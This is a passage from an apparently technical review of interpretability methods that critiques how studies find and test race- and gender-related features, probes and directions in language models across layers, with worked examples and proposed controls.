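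In both models, the best predictor was a feature for the term "African-American". Its activation alone had an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. The AUROC is the probability that a random Black patient's summary has a higher activation than a random white patient's, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5.

Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, and Ahsan and Wallace conclude that the task requires more than finding explicit mentions. How strongly this figure supports their conclusion depends on how many of the patients were Black. Suppose every mention of race was in a Black patient's summary. If half of the patients were Black, 8.6% of their summaries would mention race, and a feature responding only to these mentions would have an AUROC of 0.54. If a tenth were Black, the share would be 43% and the AUROC 0.72. Computing the AUROC only on summaries that never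 mention race would remove this uncertainty.

In the texts that activated it most, the feature responded to "Black" and "African-American", but also to gestational hypertension, preterm labour, incarceration, gunshot wounds, altercations with the police and cocaine use. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and one of the texts that activated that feature most described a patient "previously in jail for armed robbery".

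They had less success with white patients. At the middle layers they found no feature that responded only to white people, because the candidates activated on any use of "white", including "white blood cell". Clinical notes often mention white blood cells, so such a feature would be nearly useless for finding white patients.

### What a response to "incarceration" may mean

"Black" has no sense related to prison, so the ambiguity of the group's name cannot explain why the feature responds to incarceration. But "incarcerated" is ambiguous in medicine, where it can also describe a hernia in which tissue has become trapped. If the feature also responded to "incarcerated hernia", it would be responding to the word rather than the idea of prison. The examples from gpt-oss-20b clearly concern prison, and one is about a patient's son rather than the patient.

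A true correlation in the data is more plausible. Ahsan and Wallace used an existing autoencoder, so the feature's response to incarceration did not come from the hospital's notes, but the notes did influence which feature the probe selected. If more Black than white patients in these notes had been in prison, the probe would be more likely to select a feature that responds to both Black people and prison. The model could have learned that association from its training text, since the United States imprisons Black people at a higher rate than white people, and news and fiction often associate Black people with prison.

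An accurate association and a stereotype can produce the same activations. Ahsan and Wallace consider the response to gestational hypertension intuitive, because the condition is more common among Black patients, but the response to cocaine problematic. The activations alone can't support this distinction, which depends on judgements about the world and about harm.

The model's output is better evidence of a stereotype. Ahsan and Wallace asked models to invent case descriptions of patients with a given condition. When the condition was a history of cocaine abuse, the smaller model made the patient Black 88% of the time. Black people are about 13% of the US population, so for this to be accurate, cocaine abuse would have to be about 50 times as common among Black people as among everyone else, which means the model greatly exaggerates any real difference.

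This doesn't show that the feature represents race whenever it responds to prison or drugs. To test that, researchers could compare the feature's response to "a Caucasian man, currently in prison" and "a Caucasian man, currently employed". If it responds much more strongly to the first, it tracks prison even in text about a white man.

### Adding and removing the feature

To test whether the feature affects the model's judgements, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models short accounts of 500 hospital stays. The models had to state the patient's race and then say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The researchers increased the feature's activation from z to

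z′ = z + α z_max,

where z_max is the highest activation of any feature for that input and α sets the strength. The steered smaller model called every patient Black, and the larger one did so 78% of the time. The share of patients whom the models considered at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. With features for white people, it changed by −1 and 9 points. None of the models' explanations mentioned race.

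Ahsan and Wallace conclude that making a patient "more Black" raises the predicted risk. But the feature also responds to gunshot wounds and altercations with the police, so its direction may represent violence as well as race. If so, adding it could make a patient seem belligerent even if the model did not associate Black people with belligerence. The comparison with white features does not rule this out, because those features were not linked to violence in the same way and came from later layers. The researchers also chose α partly by how often it produced the answer "yes", although they used separate texts for this.

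A fairer test would state the patient's race in the text and ask the same question about belligerence. Ahsan and Wallace did this for other questions, such as whether a patient was at risk of cocaine abuse. In the three tasks about diagnoses, stating that the patient was Black rather than white raised the raw score for "yes" relative to "no" by 0.15 to 0.51. For an undecided model, this would raise the probability of "yes" from 50% to between 54% and 62%. These effects are far smaller than those of steering, though the questions were different.

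Ahsan and Wallace also set the feature to zero to see if this reduced bias. The table compares the effect of this change on the invented case descriptions with the effect of removing all the race features they had found (seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one) while the models assessed real notes.

| Condition and model | Black patients in invented cases | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | With the feature removed | Racial gap on real notes | Reduction after removing race features |
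|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse, 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% | 0.15 | none |
| Gestational hypertension, 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Uterine fibroids, 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% | 0.51 | 0.05 |

For invented cases, removing the feature worked better than instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race. But removing it had little effect for real notes and no effect on a racial gap in recommendations for pain medication. The instruction reduced the racial gap in four of the five tasks with real notes or medical scenarios, but overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

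Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more entangled with clinical concepts in realistic tasks. A simpler explanation is that the tasks require different types of answer. When the model invents a case, it has to write the patient's race, so removing a feature that promotes the word "Black" directly changes the result. When the answer is "yes" or "no", promoting that word makes no difference.

### Labels that depend on the domain

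A feature label written from general text can be wrong for specialised text. Ahsan and Wallace found that several public labels did not fit clinical notes, so they made new ones by showing another language model the ten clinical texts that activated a feature most and ten that did not activate it.

| Label from general text | Label from clinical notes |
|---|---|
| Vehicle maintenance and repairs | Medical procedures or replacements, often involving valves |
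| Highway development and improvements | Vascular access, dialysis or blood flow |
| Items and services that require stock management | Administrative actions such as scheduling and discharge |

These pairs involve different kinds of ambiguity. The first feature responds to "drives should be replaced" in general text and to "aortic valve replacement" in notes. "Replace" has the same meaning in both, so "replacing parts" would be a better label than either original. The second feature responds to "bypass", which can mean a road around a town or an operation that routes blood around a blocked artery. It may represent the word itself or the idea both senses share, a route around an obstacle. Testing the feature on texts about a "detour" and a "graft" could help decide between these, since such texts express the two senses without the shared word.

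New labels reflect the peculiarities of the texts used to write them. One of the race features in the larger model was labelled "the patient being of Russian ethnicity or speaking Russian", but Ahsan and Wallace checked it by hand and found that it responded to any ethnicity. The labelling model probably saw mostly Russian-speaking patients among the strongest examples. Similarly, the "White" directions that Hu and colleagues found in clinical notes favoured words about Russia because of who the patients were.

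Anyone who applies a public demographic label to a new kind of text should first check that the label fits that text. A feature labelled "Native American" based on news articles could respond mainly to "native apps" in software documentation, even though the feature is the same.

### Tests for features that follow words

Researchers have developed two tests for whether a feature responds to particular words rather than the concept in its label. Ma, Liang and colleagues tested features that seemed to represent reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026). For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activations differed most between written-out reasoning and ordinary web text. They then found the words that activated each feature most, such as "wait", and inserted a few of them into the ordinary text.

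The effect size is Cohen's d, the increase in average activation divided by the standard deviation. Inserting words significantly activated 45–90% of the features, depending on the combination, but this range includes effects as small as d = 0.2. In the main results, 23–66% of the features had a large effect, with d of at least 0.8. Each feature was also classified by the most successful of several ways of inserting words, which makes high values more likely.

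Ma and colleagues then had a language model look for counterexamples to 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted words. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but activated a feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate it. It succeeded for every feature, often because the feature responded to phrases such as "Let's break down". But the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and the study did not show that any feature could pass this test. Running the procedure on a feature with a well-established meaning would show whether the standard is too strict.

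Sparsity may encourage features that track particular words. Ma and colleagues use a simplified model in which an activation consists of one fixed cue and many small components that vary with the phrasing. The sparsity penalty λ shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than that to zero. Suppose that λ is 0.4, the cue has size 1, and the variation has a total size of about 1, spread over 100 perpendicular directions. The cue shrinks to 0.8 and retains 64% of its squared length. The varying components have a typical size of 0.1, so most of them become zero, and together they retain only about 1% of their squared length.

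If race behaves similarly, a feature for the word "Black" is easier to learn than one for everything that can indicate a person's race. This could be one reason *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of mortgage decisions, found no race features with sparse autoencoders even though steering affected the decisions.

The second test looks at how strongly a single word dominates the examples that activate a feature. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, analysed 3.9 million features using the twenty tokens with the highest activations for each. They define

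gap = (v_1 − v_2) / v_1,

purity = (number of entries for the most frequent token) / 20,

where v_1 and v_2 are the two highest activations. They call a feature "single-token" if the gap is at least 0.3, the purity is at least 0.6, and the token is a complete word.

By this definition, single-token features are rare. Their number equals 1.48% of the features in one layer for GPT-2 and 0.47% for Gemma-2-2B, and Llama-3.1-8B has almost none. In GPT-2, the public label contained the dominant word for only 64% of the single-token features. Removing a single-token feature usually lowered the model's score for that token, but with the Llama autoencoders the token almost always stayed near its original rank, which suggests that other features could compensate.

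### Applying the tests to group features

Neither study tested demographic features, and the injection test needs a change before researchers can use it on them. Inserting "wait" into a web page doesn't turn the page into reasoning, but inserting "African-American" before "man" in a clinical note makes the patient African-American, so a feature for the group should respond. Researchers must therefore insert words that have a different sense or describe something other than a member of the group.

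For the feature that Ahsan and Wallace found, the test texts might look like this:

| Text | What a response would suggest |
|---|---|
| "The patient reports black stools" | The feature follows the word "black" |
| "American Heart Association guidelines" | It follows "American", the last part of "African-American" |
| "Repair of an incarcerated hernia" | It follows the word "incarcerated" |
| "A Caucasian man with a history of cocaine use" | It follows drug use, whatever the patient's race |
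| "Una mujer negra de 40 años" (a Black woman aged 40) | It represents more than English spelling |

As in the study by Ma and colleagues, Cohen's d would measure how much higher the activation is on each type of text than on similar notes without the phrase. The Spanish sentence should have a control that mentions a black object, because "negra" is also the word for the colour black. Researchers could test the same texts on randomly chosen features that are active as often as the labelled one, to see how many responses to expect by chance.

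Gap and purity also need adjusting. Cho and colleagues ignore capital letters when they count tokens, which merges "Black" and "black", so a demographic test should count them separately. The gap can mislead because the list of twenty may contain the same word many times. Suppose a feature has activations of 10 and 9.8 on two occurrences of "black" and 4 on "African", its strongest response to any other word. The gap is only 0.02, although the feature prefers "black". Comparing the highest activation with the highest on a different token gives (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6.

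A feature with high purity could still represent the group if it responds to "Black" only in texts about people. Researchers should therefore record the sense of each occurrence when they measure purity. If the count ignores capitals, a feature with twenty examples of "Black patients" has the same purity as one with ten examples of "black" describing patients and ten describing cars, but the two sets of examples support very different labels.

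### Do autoencoders separate word senses?

Minegishi and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders distinguish the senses of a word. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest. For each pair, they checked whether the word's most active feature was the same in both sentences. An ideal autoencoder would use the same feature for the same meaning and different features for different meanings.

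Better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better separation of senses. Researchers developed TopK and JumpReLU to balance accuracy and sparsity better than ReLU, but ReLU had the highest F1 score on the word test, at 0.76 in GPT-2's fourth layer. Most versions of the alternatives scored between 0.62 and 0.67, and always answering "same meaning" would give 0.67. One version of JumpReLU did almost exactly that. It identified 99.5% of the pairs with the same meaning, but only half of the pairs it marked as matches were correct.

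More features helped at first. Accuracy rose from 60% with 8 times as many features as activation entries to 67% with 64 times as many, then fell slightly at 128 times. Publicly available autoencoders varied more:

| Language model | Accuracy | Same meaning, same feature | Different meanings, different features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66% | 94% | 38% |
| Pythia 70M | 51% | 72% | 32% |
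| Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 74% | 30% |

For Gemma 2 2B, the most active feature was the same for 70% of the pairs with different meanings, and overall accuracy was close to chance. Ahsan and Wallace used an autoencoder from the same collection for this model, though at a different layer. Given these results, their trouble with "white blood cell" is to be expected.

Different features don't always correspond to different senses either. Minegishi and colleagues compared "ball" as a dance with "ball" in a game of pool and listed the tokens that the strongest feature for each use promotes. For the game, these included "player" and "handler". For the dance, they included "oons", "istics" and "park", which Minegishi and colleagues partly interpret as referring to a social gathering. These tokens more likely complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark". The pair passes the test, although the feature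 for the dance seems to represent the beginning of longer words rather than a dance.

The test also considers only the strongest feature, so it would miss a weaker one that separates the senses. For "black", researchers could compare all active features in sentences such as "Asked about the man's race, she said black" and "Asked about the car's colour, she said black". A feature that is active only in the first sentence would be a good candidate for representing the group, even if a stronger feature for the word is active in both.

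Autoencoders that encode longer passages may produce features that are less tied to individual words. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averaged activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens before encoding them. In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8% represented a concept that the researchers could not reduce to a fixed phrase or format, compared with 17.2% for an autoencoder that encoded single tokens. The passage-level features also detected 66% of the passages in which a model revised its reasoning without using words like "wait", while those of two token-level autoencoders detected less than 5%.

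For race, such a feature could combine several weak hints from a passage instead of depending on the word "Black". It would also reflect the passage's topic, so a feature active throughout an article about policing could easily receive the label "Black people".

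## Comparing layers

Researchers usually study a demographic direction at a single layer. Hu and colleagues trained their race probes on the last layer, while Ahsan and Wallace took their best race predictor from a middle one. A label that fits at one layer may not fit at another, even in the same model and for the same texts. In early layers, the activation of "black" may encode little more than the word itself. In later layers it may encode whether the word refers to people or the colour, and near the output it mainly helps predict the next word.

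### Why directions change

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the difference of means also builds up by addition. If d_ℓ is the difference after layer ℓ, then

d_ℓ = d_{ℓ−1} + m_ℓ,

where m_ℓ is the layer's average output for texts about one group minus its average output for texts about the other. Suppose the direction after layer 10 is (1, 0) and represents the word "black", and the next ten layers add (0, 3), which represents associations with Black people. After layer 20 the direction is (1, 3), and its cosine with the earlier one is only 0.32. The part for the word is still there, but it now makes up a tenth of the squared length.

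The simplest check is to compute the direction at every layer and take cosines between layers. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, did this for 17 concepts, such as formality and deception, in 29 models. For each concept, Henry found the layers where the separation between texts peaked, then compared the directions at the start and end of the stretch of layers around each peak. The average cosine was 0.285. At a single layer, directions estimated from separate halves of the texts typically had a cosine of about 0.97, so sampling noise probably explains little of the change. The noise may be larger at the start of a stretch, where Henry did not measure it.

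A low cosine between layers doesn't show that a direction's meaning has changed. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, computed vectors for 201 mathematical concepts and for 20 "pseudo-concepts" made of randomly chosen texts. For both, the cosine between neighbouring layers was 0.88–0.90, and the similarity faded over 10 or 11 layers. Random texts have no common concept whose meaning could change, so the drift must come from the residual stream in general. The relations between concepts hardly changed. When Gangloff listed the similarity of every pair of concepts at two layers, the two lists agreed almost perfectly (0.98–0.99), although using the same texts at every layer may have raised the agreement.

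The relations between directions within a layer are therefore a better guide than a direction's cosine with itself at an earlier layer. Suppose that the race direction is (1, 0) and the colour direction is (0.6, 0.8) at layer 10, and that both have turned by 90 degrees by layer 20, to (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine between race at layer 10 and race at layer 20 is 0, and the cosine between race at layer 10 and colour at layer 20 is −0.8. But the cosine between race and colour is 0.6 within each layer, so their overlap has not changed. For this reason, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) recommends computing cosines within each layer before averaging them.

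If the cosine between race and colour falls, researchers can test whether the fall is larger than expected by chance. *Representations in Motion* (2026) takes the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of a model to any layer in the second half, then recomputes it many times with shuffled labels. If shuffled labels rarely produce as large a drop, the result would suggest that the model increasingly separates the group from the colour.

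Another check is to train a probe at one layer and apply it unchanged at others. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) did this with probes that predict a model's preferences. Any probe from layer 26 onwards predicted well at the other layers in that range, but probes from the early half did poorly in the late half and vice versa. The cosine similarities between the probes' weights showed a similar division.

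If a probe transfers successfully, later layers keep the information in a similar form, but the label may still be wrong. A probe for the spelling of "black" would also transfer if later layers preserve the spelling, so the test texts need to include colour sentences and names. Transfer can fail simply because activations change in size and average value with depth. The probe's constant b may then no longer lie between the two groups, so the probe puts nearly every text in one group. Checking whether the probe still ranks the texts correctly avoids this problem.

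### When a model separates word senses

Researchers can also follow the activations of one ambiguous word through the layers. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, describe a measure for words like "current", which has different senses in physics and finance. For each occurrence, a is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) to occurrences with the same sense, and b is the average distance to those with the other sense. The score is

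s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

If the average distance from "black" in a sentence about race is 0.2 to other race sentences and 0.5 to colour sentences, its score is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.6. A score near 0 means that the senses overlap.

Before the first layer, the score should be about 0 because the same token always starts with the same vector, so this score is a useful check on the texts. If the race sentences contain "Black" and the colour sentences "black", the senses will already look separate before the model has used any context. Marques and colleagues compare only two senses at a time. With a third, such as the surname Black, b would become the distance to the nearest other sense. Adding the surname could then lower the score for the racial sense even if race and colour were as far apart as before.

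*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) follows ambiguous words through the layers of GPT-2 small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). The study started with 190 sentence pairs for words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank", and 97 for words with related meanings, such as "mouse" for the animal and the device. After checks on each model, 156–167 pairs remained in the first group and 86–94 in the second.

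At every layer, the researchers measured the cosine distance between the word's two activations. They also used vocabulary reading to turn each activation into a prediction of the next token, then measured the KL divergence between the two predictions, which is 0 when they are identical and grows as they differ more. The table gives the results for words with unrelated meanings. For Llama and Qwen, it shows the divergences as ranks from 0 to 1 because some raw values were infinite.

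| Model | Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Distance (mean) | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| GPT-2 small | Divergence (mean) | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Distance (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Divergence (median rank) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distance (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Divergence (median rank) | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

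In all three models, the activations were furthest apart in the middle layers and closer again in the late ones, while the predictions diverged most at the end. Words with related meanings showed the same pattern.

The activations for two senses of a word can become more similar across layers while the model's predictions for them diverge, because cosine distance depends on the whole activation, including the part both senses share. Suppose the two senses have activations (2, 1) and (2, −1) at a middle layer, and (10, 3) and (10, −3) at a late one. The cosine distance falls from 0.40 to 0.17, although the gap between the senses in the second entry triples from 2 to 6. A small distance between the colour and racial senses of "black" in late layers is therefore weak evidence that a model has merged them.

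The rise in divergence is harder to interpret. Scott and colleagues kept only pairs for which the model's predictions clearly differed, so some divergence at the final layer was guaranteed. The values for earlier layers also depend on vocabulary reading, which is unreliable at those layers.

To check whether the distances came from a word's position or grammatical role, the researchers compared the same word in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama, the median distances between reordered uses were 0.113 in early layers, 0.223 in middle layers and 0.190 in late layers, compared with 0.483, 0.546 and 0.482 for words with unrelated meanings. Position and role therefore explain only part of the distance.

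But the reordered sentences share nearly all their words, while the sentences for two senses of "bank" do not. A stricter control would use "bank" in the same sense in unrelated sentences, such as one about a loan and one about a robbery. Without it, different wording could account for much of the distance. Some of the pairs also cannot show any separation, because a word's activations in these models do not depend on the words after it. For example, the study pairs "I need a pen for writing" with "I need a pen for pigs", but "pen" has identical activations at every layer in both sentences.

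Scott and colleagues then used activation patching on pairs of sentences with the word in the same position. They replaced the word's activation in one sentence with its activation from the other, and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those for the other sentence. For words with unrelated meanings, the overlap was 23–34% in early layers, 66–79% in middle layers and 95–97% in late layers.

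The late activations determine the prediction even though they are closer together. In the last layer this is unavoidable, since the model computes the next token from the word's final activation. The result is compatible with the experiment by Sun and colleagues in which injecting a racial sense worked best in early layers, because the model in that experiment gave its answer several tokens after the word.

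In the last experiment, Scott and colleagues set the activations at one layer to zero and measured how much separation disappeared in the layers after it. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing early layers removed nearly all of the distance between the senses, while zeroing late layers removed about 10% in GPT-2 and 5% in Qwen. In Llama, the distance fell by only 4–14% on average, whichever part of the model they changed, but the divergence between predictions fell by 95–100%. They could not explain why Llama differed from Qwen, which has a similar design. The layers that are important for separating senses may therefore vary between models.

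### A race difference that grows with depth

Tripathy and Buckmann, in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, followed a difference between racial groups through the 48 layers of Google's Gemma 3 12B. They created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, but one had a name associated with Black people and the other a name associated with White people. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.27% of those with White-associated names, and its decisions differed in only 22 pairs.

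The activations differed more systematically. At the last token of the prompt, the length of the mean difference between the groups rose from about 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies information about race, then suppresses it in the last layer as a kind of fail-safe.

However, activations also tend to grow with depth. Tripathy and Buckmann report that the difference was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46. The table uses invented lengths to show how a difference can grow without amplification. The placebo difference is between two sets of names from the same group.

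| Layer | Length of activations | Race difference | Share of length | Placebo difference | Share of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 4 | 0.4% |
| 24 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 40 | 0.4% |
| 46 | 120,000 | 1,200 | 1% | 480 | 0.4% |

The race difference grows 120-fold, but so does everything else. Each layer normalizes the residual stream before using it, which cancels the overall growth, so the layer after 46 receives the same relative difference as the layer after 12. To show amplification, the share would have to rise. Tripathy and Buckmann define such a share as

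ρ_ℓ = ‖μ_ℓ‖ / (½ (‖h̄_B‖ + ‖h̄_W‖)),

where μ_ℓ is the mean difference at layer ℓ, and h̄_B and h̄_W are the average activations for the two groups.

This ratio can also mislead, because a few very large entries can dominate an activation's length and make every difference look small. Henry instead divides the distance between the two groups' averages by the typical spread of texts within each group, which is closer to measuring how well the groups separate.

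The fall to 8 in the last layer may have nothing to do with race either. Tripathy and Buckmann used the Transformers software library, which usually returns the last layer's activations after the final normalization. This rescaling would shrink the difference without suppressing any information.

To test whether the difference affects decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of it to the activations for 100 pairs. At layers 18–24, adding 40 times the Black-minus-White difference turned almost all of the 32 approvals for White-associated names into denials. Doing the same in early and late layers had little effect. Subtracting the difference from applications with Black-associated names, or starting from denials, changed far fewer decisions. If the difference is 1% of an activation, 40 times the difference is 40% of the activation, which is a large disturbance.

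Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the differences from late layers are still relevant to the decision, but that the model has learned not to use them in those layers. To test whether late layers are insensitive because the differences there are mostly noise, they took the differences from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 and added them at layer 24. The difference from layer 46 reversed every approval when multiplied by only 10.

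The greater length of the late vectors could also explain this result, since Tripathy and Buckmann describe no rescaling. With the invented lengths in the table, 10 times the difference from layer 46 has a length of 12,000, compared with 4,000 for 40 times the difference from layer 24. The late difference also contains the earlier one:

μ_46 = μ_24 + (m_25 + … + m_46).

Adding μ_46 at layer 24 also adds μ_24, unless later layers cancel it, so μ_46 could change decisions even if everything the later layers contributed were noise. A fairer test would remove the part of μ_46 that lies along μ_24, shorten the rest to the length of μ_24, and compare its effect with that of random vectors of the same length.

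### What the placebo rules out

Tripathy and Buckmann's placebo test paired applications whose names came from the same racial group. The resulting differences were much smaller, in length and as a share of the activations, and adding them reversed far fewer approvals. This makes it unlikely that just any two sets of names would produce the race result.

The placebo does not rule out other systematic differences between Black-associated and White-associated names. In the earlier formula d = g + (p_B − p_W)t, g is the effect of the group and t is the effect of a name being a single token. Two sets of names from the same group have the same g and usually similar shares of single-token names, so both terms nearly cancel. The placebo difference would therefore be small whether the race difference came mainly from the group or mainly from tokenization. For the same reason, the placebo does not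 rule out effects of name frequency or of the social class or generation that a name suggests.

A placebo for these factors would compare common with rare White-associated names, or single-token names with names split into several tokens. The vectors should also have equal length, because a shorter vector changes the activations less when multiplied by the same number.

Tripathy and Buckmann also looked for race features with sparse autoencoders at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41. They ranked the features by how strongly their activations varied with race after controlling for the county and financial details, but the top features had no meaning related to race. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that race is spread over many features, or that autoencoders with about 16,000 features are too small to isolate it.

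The choice of token could be another reason. The researchers compared activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model writes its decision, but a feature for Black people might be active only at the name. A difference of 1% may also be smaller than an autoencoder's error in reconstructing the activation.

The main pattern of similar decisions and growing differences also appeared in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, but steering did not have the same effects. Qwen was most sensitive in later layers, and approvals for Black-associated names changed most. Llama's decisions did not change reliably. At its sensitive layers, the two permitted answers had a combined probability below 50%, so steering had probably disrupted the task.

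### Vocabulary reading before the last layers

Vocabulary reading treats a vector as if it came from the end of the model, so for an earlier layer it ignores everything the remaining layers would do. In *Lexical Reference Frames*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this error in OLMo3-7B (32 layers) and SmolLM3-3B (36 layers). For a given activation and token, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activation would most increase the token's final score relative to the average token, taking the remaining layers into account. They compared this direction with the one vocabulary reading uses for the same token.

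After layer 16 of OLMo3-7B, the two directions were 75 degrees apart on average, a cosine of 0.26. Four layers before the output, they were still at least 41 degrees apart, a cosine of about 0.75.

The right direction for a token depends on the text, so a better fixed direction for each token would not solve the problem. If the right directions for one token in different texts have an average cosine of κ with each other, no single direction can have an average cosine above √κ with them. In the middle of each model, this limit was 0.35 for OLMo3 and 0.30 for SmolLM3. The limit also applies to the Jacobian lens, a newer method that accounts for the average effect of the remaining layers over many texts.

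Averaged over layers, the top token from vocabulary reading matched the model's top prediction for only 15% of activations in OLMo3 and 4% in SmolLM3. Gu and colleagues also ran activations through the remaining layers with a simplified form of attention, and the resulting top token matched for 86% of activations in both models. Their method is therefore much closer to how the model uses an activation. However, this agreement doesn't prove that earlier layers already represent the answer, and if they don't, the low match rate of vocabulary reading isn't a flaw in that method.

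An example from Gu and colleagues shows how vocabulary reading can mislead. After "A review of Boulter's performance in The", OLMo3 predicts "Guardian". Vocabulary reading gives "oretical" after layer 4, "orem" after layer 16 and "odor" after layer 20, and gives "Guardian" only in later layers. Their method gives "Guardian" from layer 16. The fragments probably come from the spelling of the current word, "The", which they extend to "Theoretical", "Theorem" and "Theodor". A middle-layer direction for "Black" might similarly favour "berry" and "smith", and a reader could wrongly conclude that it represents only spelling.

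A direction can also separate texts about a concept without promoting the concept's name. Gangloff compared vectors for mathematical concepts with the directions that most strongly promote the first token of each concept's name, using the Jacobian lens to account for later layers. For concepts with single-token names, the cosines in a 7-billion-parameter model ranged from −0.06 to 0.11, with a median of 0.02. Most were about as small as those between unrelated directions. It is therefore weak evidence against a racial label if "Black" is missing from a middle-layer token list.

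This problem does not arise for the final-layer race probes of Hu and colleagues. The error is smaller for their neurons from the last four layers, though it may still change a list. Nayeem and Rafiei compared adjectives for different names at a middle layer, so the gaps they found may not reflect what the model would go on to predict.

Researchers can add a small amount of a middle-layer direction to the model's activations on many texts, run the rest of the model, and list the tokens whose probabilities change most.

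### Choosing and reporting a layer

Researchers often choose the layer where a direction or probe separates the groups best, but this choice can be unstable. Gangloff looked for the best layer of a 64-layer model on each of 30 random halves of the texts. It was layer 24 for ten halves and layer 60 for the other twenty.

Choosing the best layer after seeing the test results also overstates that layer's accuracy. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 70% at all 32 layers of a model, and the test has 100 texts. If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest-scoring layer would score about 79% on average. The real overstatement is smaller because neighbouring layers make similar errors.

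Cyberey and colleagues avoided this inflation by using separate texts to choose the layer. For their gender vectors, they also excluded the 5% of layers nearest the output. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) chose a layer within the training data for each of eight test groups, then repeated the analysis with one fixed layer per model family. For one family, the chosen layers ranged from 27 to 45. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) also reports the best result in hindsight, but only as an upper bound.

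A direction's label may fit best at a different layer from the one where probes are most accurate. In *It's How You Ask*, probes for gender-associated writing style were most accurate at layer 5 of Llama-3.2-3B (98.8%). Probes for the gender of the name at the end of the prompt also peaked there, but at only 71.7%. If style and gender are correlated in a contrast set, a "female" direction from layer 5 may mostly represent style.

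Claims about where a model stores gender also depend on the method. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) found more gender neurons in early layers with its own method, while competing methods tended to find more in later ones.

Comparisons between layers should also take depth into account. Henry found that removing directions just after the stretches of layers in which they turned reduced the separation at the output more than removing them at the peaks did in 69% of cases. But these layers did better than others at a similar depth in only 53% of cases, which is consistent with chance. The advantage therefore came from intervening later, when the model has fewer layers left to restore the information.

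Researchers should report a layer both by number and as a share of the model's depth. As *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* points out, layer 24 is 86% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B but only 71% of the way through Ministral-3-8B. Researchers should also say which texts they used to choose the layer and give results for other layers.

The most useful results for an ambiguous group word come from repeating the earlier sense test at several layers. The table shows invented results for "black", using the direction computed at each layer. Each number is the difference between the projections for "black" and "white", or for the two sets of names, divided by the typical spread of projections at that layer. Without this division, later layers could have larger numbers simply because their activations are larger.

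| Depth | Race sentences | Colour sentences | Neutral sentences | Names | What the direction probably represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.0 | The word itself |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | The group |
| 95% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.2 | Mostly the word, with a weak link to the group |

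## Testing an interpretation by changing activations

Token lists, sense tests and layer comparisons show what a direction is associated with. To find out whether the model uses the direction, researchers change activations along it and measure how the output changes. Earlier sections described several such experiments: injecting a racial sense of "black", steering with an "African-American" feature, steering mortgage decisions and reversing neurons. In each case the answers changed, but something other than race could have caused the change.

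### What each kind of change can show

There are three common interventions. If u is a direction of length 1, h is the activation and h_s is the activation from another text (the source), the new activation h′ is

- steering: h′ = h + αu
- ablation: h′ = h − (h·u)u
- replacement: h′ = h + (h_s·u − h·u)u

Steering shows that the output can respond to the direction, even if ordinary texts never move the activation that far. Ablation shows that the output depended on the direction in the tested texts, if removing it did not damage the model in general. Replacement shows that the difference between two texts' activations along u is enough to change the answer. For a subspace (a set of several directions), the formulas use the whole part of the activation that lies in the subspace.

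None of these results identifies what the direction represents. For example, the invented direction d = (0.8, 0.6) mixes the group with the colour. If a decision depends only on the colour, which later layers read with the weights (0, 1.25), adding d raises the decision score by 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75. An auditor who had labelled d "Black" would wrongly conclude that the decision depends on race.

### Searching for a race subspace

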